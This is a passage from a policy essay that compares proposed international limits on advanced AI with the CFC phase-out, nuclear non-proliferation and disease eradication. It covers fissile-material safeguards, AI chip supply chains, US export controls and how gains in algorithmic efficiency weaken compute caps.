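AI equipment is easier to convert than CFC equipment was, because a data centre that runs an agent can also run a narrow model or a Scientist AI. Replacing one kind of AI with another would therefore waste little of the investment, whereas a limit on total computation could leave expensive chips idle.

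### Whether AI companies would support limits

DuPont could back an international limit on CFCs because they were a small part of its business. Anthropic depends entirely on AI and has promised to pay for computing for years to come. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts its purchase and lease commitments at more than $70 billion over the next 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030. Anthropic therefore cannot easily retreat to a smaller market.

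Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down. Moran quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless its competitors do. DuPont took a similar position on CFCs until March 1988. Amodei's appeal helps governments that want a common limit, but it does not show that Anthropic would accept a limit that cost it most of its sales.

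DuPont could also hope to sell the replacements for CFCs. In AI, the main developer of a proposed substitute, Scientist AI, is a non-profit, LawZero. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, by its founder (Bengio, 2026), urges researchers at the leading companies to quit. Nvidia may find a change easier to accept than those companies would, since it can sell chips for either kind of system. In July 2026 LawZero announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026). But Nvidia would lose sales under any limit that reduced demand for chips.

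If a large developer built a safer system that customers liked, it might well lobby for rules that its competitors could not meet. Regulators would then have to decide whether the system was actually safer. Chemists could confirm that HFC-134a contained no chlorine, but there is no comparable test for hidden goals in an AI system. A rule favouring safe AI would also give every company a reason to describe its own product as safe.

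## Nuclear weapons: controlling a scarce material

The campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons has concentrated on controlling the material that a bomb needs, which some writers now compare with AI chips, and on giving governments reasons not to want the bomb. No harmless product can replace nuclear weapons as HFC-134a replaced CFC-12, because governments want them for their power to destroy, and nobody can withdraw the knowledge of how they work.

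### Why the material is the obstacle

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began an experiment to test whether young physicists with no weapons experience could design a nuclear bomb from published sources. Within three years they had a design the laboratory considered credible. But they did not have to produce the fissile material for it. The wartime Manhattan Project had spent more than 80% of its money on the plants that made this material, and about 4% on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

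A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Uranium is common, but only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to 3–5% for most power stations and to about 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and reprocessing plants separate it from the used fuel. A state with uranium mines and ordinary reactors still needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant to make a bomb, unless it gets the material from elsewhere. Inspectors and exporters therefore watch enrichment and reprocessing more closely than anything else.

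Both kinds of plant also serve civilian industry, and an enrichment plant built to make reactor fuel can make weapons material too. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists enrichment plants in 14 states, six of which have no nuclear weapons. By its figures, Russia has about 44% of the world's enrichment capacity, and Russia, China, France and Urenco, a company with British, Dutch and German roots, together have more than 99%.

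These few suppliers can control the trade in reactor fuel, but a weapons programme needs far less enrichment capacity. North Korea's known enrichment plant has less than half a percent of the capacity of Urenco's plant in Germany. A government can hope to hide a plant of that size. CFC production was harder to hide because it had to reach thousands of tonnes to matter.

### The treaty and the exporters

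The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It counts as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help anyone else obtain nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states undertake to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

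In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who directs grants for work on nuclear risks, describes the early Non-Proliferation Treaty as more of a signal than a barrier. France and China did not join until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also stayed out, and several of them were working on weapons. The treaty was originally set to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It now has 191 members, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026).

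India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and it persuaded exporting states to act. Later that year, a group of them published a "trigger list" of items they would sell only if the IAEA could inspect their use. The main suppliers also began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to be especially cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group's guidelines are voluntary, but members write them into their own export laws.

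A determined buyer could get round these rules. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs home in the 1970s. Pakistan bought many of the parts from European firms, often choosing items too ordinary to appear on any control list. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan still needed about a decade to become capable of building a bomb, so the controls gave other governments time to press it to stop, but it carried on.

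### How inspectors keep track

Safeguards begin with a declaration. The state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and gives it the design of each plant. Operators keep accounts much as a bank does, and inspectors compare the books with what they count, weigh and sample. For any period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because no measurement is perfect. To decide how large a gap matters, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA aims to notice within about a month if that much material in a directly usable form has gone missing.

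Bookkeeping alone cannot achieve this at a large plant. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which its owners plan to start in 2027, can process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1% of that fuel, or 8 tonnes, is plutonium. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The IAEA also uses seals and cameras so that inspectors don't have to measure everything again at each visit. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records whether anyone has moved it. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

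All this concerned material that states had declared. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors had regularly visited its declared material and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly in uninspected buildings at the same research centre.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol has to report much more, including its uranium mines and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared material. But joining is voluntary. The IAEA reports that in 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements and 137 of these also had the protocol in force. It concluded that all nuclear material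 was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For another 61, it concluded only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use.

Safeguards can reveal that a state is diverting nuclear material, but they cannot stop the state from using it. The IAEA's board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto a response.

### The record

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might be able to have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today:

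| State | First test | Warheads, January 2026 | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Russia | 1949 | 5,420 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | 370 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| China | 1964 | 620 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| India | 1974 | 190 | Never joined |
| Israel | None confirmed | 90 | Never joined |
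| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | Left in 2003 |

The warhead figures are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), and include retired warheads that await dismantling.

Judging the campaign against Kennedy's warning exaggerates what it achieved, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger. Robichaud reports in Asterisk that the warning rested on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. Half of them (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually did, though not all within that time. Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden did not. The study left out Pakistan and North Korea, which also acquired them.

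The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than four fifths, from about 70,000 in 1986 to 12,187. Most of that fall came from agreements and unilateral cuts by Washington and Moscow around the end of the Cold War. The total is still falling slightly, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. Military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads, grew by about 130 warheads in 2025.

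South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up. It had six when President F.W. de Klerk decided to end the programme in 1989. Soviet-backed Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, and the government was preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid, so the threats that had led it to build the bombs were receding. South Africa dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, but did not disclose them publicly until 1993. Inspectors then compared its production records with its stocks and found no sign that anything was missing. South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium, under safeguards.

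Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited Soviet weapons when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads on its territory and Kazakhstan about 1,400, though Moscow controlled the means of launching them. By the end of 1996 all three had sent the warheads to Russia in return for economic help and security assurances. Russia and other states promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, but Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. Russia and Belarus now claim that Russian nuclear weapons are back in Belarus, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

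North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it had admitted, and in 2003 it left the treaty. It has since carried out six tests. SIPRI estimates that it may have assembled about 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more. It is also enlarging its enrichment plant at Yongbyon, and finished the outside of the extension in late October 2026, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

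### Iran and the weakening of the rules

Iran belongs to the NPT and says it does not want a bomb, but by June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. No civilian power station in the country needed uranium enriched to that level. The stock contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would have had to enrich it further to reach the usual level for weapons.

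Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Inspections stopped when the attacks began, according to an IAEA report (2025). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November (IAEA, 2025). Another war began in February 2026. In June, Pandey (2026) reported in *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* that Grossi expected access to the enrichment sites under an interim agreement between Iran and the United States.

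That had not happened by November. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other site, and in the same month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran has declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains any material, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. Iran says it still meets its NPT obligations but cannot allow inspections while it faces threats of further attack.

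Grossi said on 18 November that his agency could not say where Iran's material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*. The bombing probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but inspectors have been unable to track the existing stock for about 18 months. If they return, they will have to reconstruct what happened in the meantime, because unbroken seals and camera records are useful only while someone can check them. Some Iranians want their country to leave the treaty, as North Korea did.

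The United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals, also no longer have any agreement limiting their number of warheads. New START, a 2010 treaty, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and required them to exchange data. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Kristensen and Korda add that the public has lost a source of official figures on both arsenals. SIPRI expects the world total to start rising in the coming years, because Russia and the United States are dismantling fewer old warheads while new deployments accelerate. China is expanding its arsenal fastest, and France announced an increase in March 2026.

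NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they need unanimity to adopt a final document. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The 2026 conference ended without one on 22 May, after four weeks. Negotiators had already removed from the draft an accusation that Iran was breaking its obligations, a passage expressing concern about North Korea's programme, and a direct call for Washington and Moscow to replace New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran.

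The treaty remains in force without these documents, and no member left after the failures of 2015 and 2022. But the states without nuclear weapons accepted the treaty partly in exchange for progress on disarmament, and they can see that the nuclear-weapon states are rearming.

### Why so few states built the bomb

About 30 to 40 states have explored nuclear weapons, depending on what historians count as exploring, and ten have built them. Most other governments had no enemy against whom a bomb would have helped, or no realistic prospect of making one, so their abstention is weak evidence that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works. The 20 to 30 states that showed some interest and then stopped are a better test.

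Supply controls cannot explain the restraint of the industrial countries among them. Sweden and Australia gave up their plans before the exporters organised in 1974. Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium today, and Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium. The 8.6 tonnes held in Japan alone amount to more than a thousand significant quantities. Controls mattered more for states with little industry. Libya sought a bomb for decades and bought centrifuge equipment from Khan, but it never had a working enrichment plant and abandoned the attempt in 2003. The good record of states under safeguards also partly reflects who signs up, since a government that does not want a bomb has little reason to refuse inspectors.

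An ally's promise of protection is the closest substitute for nuclear weapons. It helps explain why West Germany and Japan did not build their own, despite having powerful enemies nearby. Yet Britain and France built theirs while members of NATO, the American-led alliance. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. Sweden and Switzerland gave up the idea of building nuclear weapons even though they had no formal allies.

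Protection was most effective when the protector threatened to withdraw it. South Korea and Taiwan both began secret weapons work but stopped under American pressure because they depended on the United States for their defence. Pakistan depended on the United States less, and American pressure on it was less consistent. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of the nuclear programme, then restored it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it needed Pakistan's help. North Korea continued its weapons programme despite years of UN sanctions.

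Force has had mixed results too. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Syria is not known to have tried again, but Iraq responded by expanding its secret enrichment work, which inspectors discovered in 1991.

Cost did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from building nuclear weapons, though both were poor. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who began the Pakistani programme, had said that his people would eat grass if necessary to get the bomb. Supply controls raise the cost, but this probably matters mainly to governments that are undecided.

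Robichaud thinks that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or sanctions. This is hard to test, because a government that has no use for the bomb will readily condemn it. Argentina and Brazil offer some support for Robichaud's view. They ended their rival programmes as civilian governments replaced military ones, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other, because each needed to know that the other had stopped. Regional treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones give neighbours similar reassurance. However, several European governments, including Germany's, have shown interest in French or British nuclear protection to supplement America's, which suggests that the norm is not strong enough by itself.

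A combination of causes explains the cases better than any single cause. Most states never wanted the bomb, and allies persuaded or forced several others to stop. Controls on the material slowed the work enough to give that persuasion a chance, and they stopped a few weak programmes altogether. Only the controls could be applied in the same way everywhere, because the effect of a guarantee or a threat depends on which state makes it and how much the other state needs its support.

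### What remains

Highly enriched uranium can be diluted so that it can't be used in weapons unless it is enriched again. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of it, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. Plutonium is harder to get rid of, and its main isotope has a half-life of 24,000 years. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world has about 565 tonnes of separated plutonium, including 140 tonnes in weapons or available for them. Russia had pledged never again to use 25 tonnes of old weapons plutonium for military purposes, but a law it passed in October 2025 may have cancelled that pledge.

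Nine states also keep their arsenals, and Robichaud counts about two dozen others that retain some ability to build weapons as a hedge. Japan or Germany could probably build them within a few years if its government decided to. The campaign has therefore achieved control in the Dahlem sense. Even if the nuclear states dismantled every warhead, inspectors would still have to watch the enrichment and reprocessing plants for as long as anyone ran them, so disarmament would be elimination, not eradication.

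## Whether advanced AI depends on a few suppliers

Makers of AI chips depend on fewer suppliers than refrigerator makers or nuclear power stations ever did, and one of those suppliers has no competitor. Governments that wanted to limit AI would therefore probably start with chips. The United States has already used this dependence against China, with mixed results. Any limit on computing power also weakens over time, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less.

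### From the printing machine to the finished model

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which a machine makes by firing a laser at tens of thousands of molten tin droplets a second. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies these machines, according to MacroPolo, a now-closed American research group that studied China's economy. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. ASML sold 48 of them in 2025, according to Parallel's *Semiconductors Market Research Report*, which cites ASML's annual report.

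TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. MacroPolo names Samsung of South Korea as the only other large producer at this level, though Intel has since begun production in the United States. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it working. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make HBM in large quantities. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging.

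Memory is now the tightest of these supplies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that memory made up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025. All three memory manufacturers had practically sold out, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. These manufacturers also depend on ASML for EUV equipment. *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply* (Garg, 2026) reports that SK Hynix plans to buy about $8 billion of this equipment by the end of 2027.

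Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on sale, but estimates of its share differ. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts it at over 80%, while Peddie's *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* counts 108 companies and gives Nvidia 95%. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), chips designed by Google provide about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, so neither figure can be Nvidia's share of all the computing power in use.

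Google is also the largest owner of AI computing power, with about a quarter of the total. Five American companies together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. MUFG puts China's share at 15%, apparently based on an older count of large computing clusters by location rather than by owner.

| Step | Main companies | Countries | Share |
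|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | All |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | TSMC about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Practically all |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States, China | Large majority |
| Ownership of computing power | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | United States | 71% |
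| Electricity | Thousands of power stations | Most countries | No dominant supplier |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies | United States, China | No lasting leader |

The last two steps are the least concentrated. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's consumption. A data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips, but many countries could supply that. Among developers, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* shows OpenAI with the highest score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities in September 2026, at 166, and Anthropic close behind at 164. Both companies rent almost all their computing, so a government could put pressure on them through the companies they rent from.

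About 20 companies made most CFCs, and four suppliers have nearly all the world's uranium enrichment capacity. Small producers still mattered in both cases, as North Korea's enrichment plant and China's illegal CFC-11 production show. Nobody has built a small, secret factory for leading AI chips, and a modern chip factory costs roughly $20 billion. The main suppliers therefore control access to AI chips more fully than DuPont controlled access to CFCs or Urenco controlled access to enriched uranium.

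### How chips differ from fissile material

Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips. A limit on training could therefore tolerate some chip smuggling, whereas a limit on plutonium could not, because eight kilograms may be enough for a bomb. But Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a trained model can run on a single cluster of only a few chips. If the model is dangerous, governments have to stop training before it finishes or else monitor much smaller clusters.

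Industries outside AI also need advanced chips. The four largest American designers of AI chips took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, and most of the rest went into products such as phones and computers. A general cut in TSMC's output would hurt these industries too. By contrast, the same four companies took over 90% of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so governments could restrict those two supplies with much less harm outside AI.

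Factories make AI chips by the million, so no inspectorate could weigh and sample them as the IAEA does plutonium. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that by January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. But chips also go out of date quickly, while plutonium made in the 1940s is still usable. By then the H100 already brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue.

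This rapid replacement would help a new system of control. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that the last two years' shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips never wore out. If governments registered every new chip, they would cover most of the world's computing power in about two years without finding any old ones. That depends on production continuing to grow. If a treaty cut production, old, unregistered chips would remain a large share of the total for longer, and Barnett thinks these would be considerably harder to track than new ones.

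### What the United States has gained from its controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad, because their manufacturers depend on American technology. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never allowed ASML to sell China an EUV machine. The controls are meant to slow China, particularly its armed forces, and do not limit what American companies may build. They are still the best available test of how much control the supply chain gives.

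Buyers stockpiled when they could. Epoch estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new American rules blocked those sales.

The US has also changed its rules on which chips China may buy. It barred Nvidia's newest designs, Blackwell and Rubin, but let vetted Chinese companies buy the older H20 and H200 with a 25% tariff. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. It then stopped selling them, although it still had permission. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason.

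Chinese companies have two main ways around the rules: smuggling chips and renting them. Researchers cited by Epoch estimate that over 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China illicitly in 2024, though with great uncertainty. In one American criminal case, the accused allegedly used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, to hide that the real ones had gone to China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that, by renting, a Chinese company could legally use a chip abroad that it could not legally buy.

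New American rules in November 2026 addressed both. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and data centres with American AI chips must check their customers more carefully, according to wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. The same article reports that the treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of holding back tighter controls. Having only a few suppliers makes control possible, but it also requires lasting support from the governments that oversee them.

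The controls have probably limited the amount of computing power in China. Its share of the world total has fallen, and Epoch doubts that smuggling could add the millions of chips needed to come near the American companies. The effect on Chinese models is less clear. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier when it appeared, as evidence that good algorithms can make up for restricted hardware. But the Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If that is right, some of China's success comes from gaps in the controls and is weaker evidence that developers can manage without the hardware.

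China is also trying to replace its foreign suppliers. By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least as measured by the chips' rated speed, partly because official Nvidia exports had paused. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, has to use older printing machines, which makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. The official target for that was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

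American export controls gave China a strong reason to develop its own alternative to ASML's machines. If it succeeds, ASML will no longer be the only supplier, and a future agreement to limit AI by restricting these machines will need China's consent as well as the Netherlands'. Using ASML's monopoly against a rival may therefore end that monopoly before governments can use it to enforce a shared limit on AI.

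### Why a limit on training compute weakens

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of ability. Researchers often express its effect as

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

If developers find methods that need a third as much compute, the same chips can do the work of three times as many. Both better algorithms and better data can reduce the compute needed. A fixed cap on training compute therefore permits more capable models every year and becomes less effective, much as DDT did when mosquitoes became resistant.

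Suppose governments cap training at one hundredth of the compute in today's largest run. If efficiency grows g times a year, a permitted run can match today's largest after

t = ln 100 / ln g

years. At 3 times a year this takes about 4.2 years, but at 16 times only 1.7. The value of g therefore decides whether a cap gives governments years to work in or only months, and researchers disagree widely about it.

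The most often cited figure, a factor of 3 a year, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which examined models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, and leaves out the later training that has recently brought large gains. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also reports a factor of about 3, but for the falling price of running open models rather than the compute needed to train them.

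Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a longer record. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale of capability, C. They then assumed

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. In frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, and their average estimate of k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The weak point is k, which they could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models. Two of the families give 4 or 5 times a year and the newest gives 20. Their full range is 1 to 50.

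MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how much less compute later developers need each year to match a capability that someone has already reached. For each level of capability, the author fitted a line through the 2023–2025 models that reached it with the least compute. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 60-fold. He expects about a 20-fold reduction over the next year, with an 80% chance that it will be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

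Fitting a trend line to so few models can give absurd results. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho notes that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, which would imply that efficiency grows over 200 million times a year. Developers can also train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at other work. Ho guesses that the gain, including later stages of training, is 10 times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only 1.6 times a year if the data and the size of the model stay the same.

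| Yearly gain | What it measures | Years to offset a 100-fold cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Algorithms alone, with data and model size fixed (Gundlach) | 9.8 |
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 (Ho's 2024 study) | 4.2 |
| 6× | Capability of frontier models on many benchmarks (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 |
| 10× | Best guess for all training (Epoch AI) | 2.0 |
| 16× | Catch-up, median (MIRI) | 1.7 |
| 60× | Catch-up, weighted average (MIRI) | 1.1 |

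The high figures are probably the relevant ones for matching today's best models, because those models already exist and developers can use them to train smaller ones. In this method, called distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of that model's training compute. But distillation does not take a small model far beyond the larger one. If every developer obeyed the cap, nobody would train a better model to distill from, and progress past today's level would probably be much slower than 16-fold a year.

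A cap would also stop the growth in training compute, which Bengio and colleagues report has been about fivefold a year for the largest models. Efficiency grows threefold a year, so effective compute grows fifteenfold a year without a cap and threefold with one.

Governments could lower the cap as efficiency improves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that experts revise it regularly, using tests that show when a model has reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. The Montreal Protocol's parties similarly tightened their limits. But as a compute cap falls, it applies to ever smaller machines. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency would let someone train an equally capable one on ten. That gain would take about eight years if efficiency tripled each year, or about five if it rose sixfold each year. *Mechanisms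 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring has to cover a large amount of computing from the start or keep expanding.

### Whether a cap would slow the research too

The years in the table assume that research would continue as before under a cap. It might not, because researchers need compute to find and test better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago study that found the largest advances needed a great deal of compute.

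Some methods also save compute only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in experiments of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The study attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. At very small scales, a decade of progress may have raised efficiency only 20-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that without growing compute, algorithms would have appeared to improve far less.

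This would make a cap more durable, but the evidence for it is limited. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the study extrapolates the results to models 100,000 times larger. It did not test better data or later training. Ho observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and worked out how much compute the original experiments had used. Half would have been possible for a researcher limited to eight H100 chips, or to the number of operations OpenAI used in 2019 to train GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. Nine needed almost no compute. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight chips.

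Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so developing the innovations took more compute than the figures show. They also leave out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Counting innovations treats them as equally useful, although the half that a strict cap would have blocked might have included some of the most valuable. Among experiments that use a significant amount of compute, the amount used has grown about 2.5-fold each year. If that continues, the typical one in 2028 will use 10^24 operations, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress.

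Today's largest training runs use more than 10^26 operations, so a cap 100 times lower would still allow an experiment of over 10^24. Such a cap would leave most research untouched for the next few years. It would also miss much of the computing that companies use for research, since final training runs account for a minority of that spending, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Governments could slow the research more by limiting all the chips a laboratory uses, but researchers would then have a strong incentive to look for methods that need fewer. I expect such a limit would hold somewhat longer than the table suggests, though not for decades.

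Barnett (2026) argues that governments would need to restrict some AI research for a limit to last more than a few months. Few people can advance the frontier, so other states might notice if a government recruited them for a secret programme. That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

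## Why states join, pay and stay

Few companies can supply advanced AI chips, and their governments can use those companies to enforce a limit on AI, but only if the governments want one. The earlier campaigns also depended on what governments wanted. Each state had to join, pay and keep going when its own part of the problem looked solved. In deciding whether to do so, it usually weighed its own costs and benefits rather than the world's.

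### The weakest link

Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, meaning the result depends on the participant who does least. If an infection survives in even one country, all the others have to keep vaccinating. Botswana, for example, eliminated smallpox, but the disease then returned from South Africa.

The holdout can be smaller than a country. In 2003 the government of Kano, a state in northern Nigeria, refused to take part in a national round of polio vaccination after Muslim leaders there claimed that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that cause sterility. As a result, the European Union would not pay for the Nigerian round because it expected the money to be wasted, and nine countries that had been free of polio imported it from Nigeria that year, according to a chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Infectious Disease* (2006).

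A single holdout mattered less for the ozone layer than for smallpox eradication, because ozone damage depends on the world's total emissions. A country that kept one small CFC factory would have delayed the recovery without preventing it. AI would be closer to smallpox if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger everyone.

### When the last country will not finish

Scott Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), combined the mathematics of epidemics with game theory to find out when countries would finish an eradication campaign by themselves. Barrett, an economist, treats all countries as alike and uses the basic reproduction number, R0, together with four other quantities:

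- c is the cost of immunising one person, including the risk of side effects.
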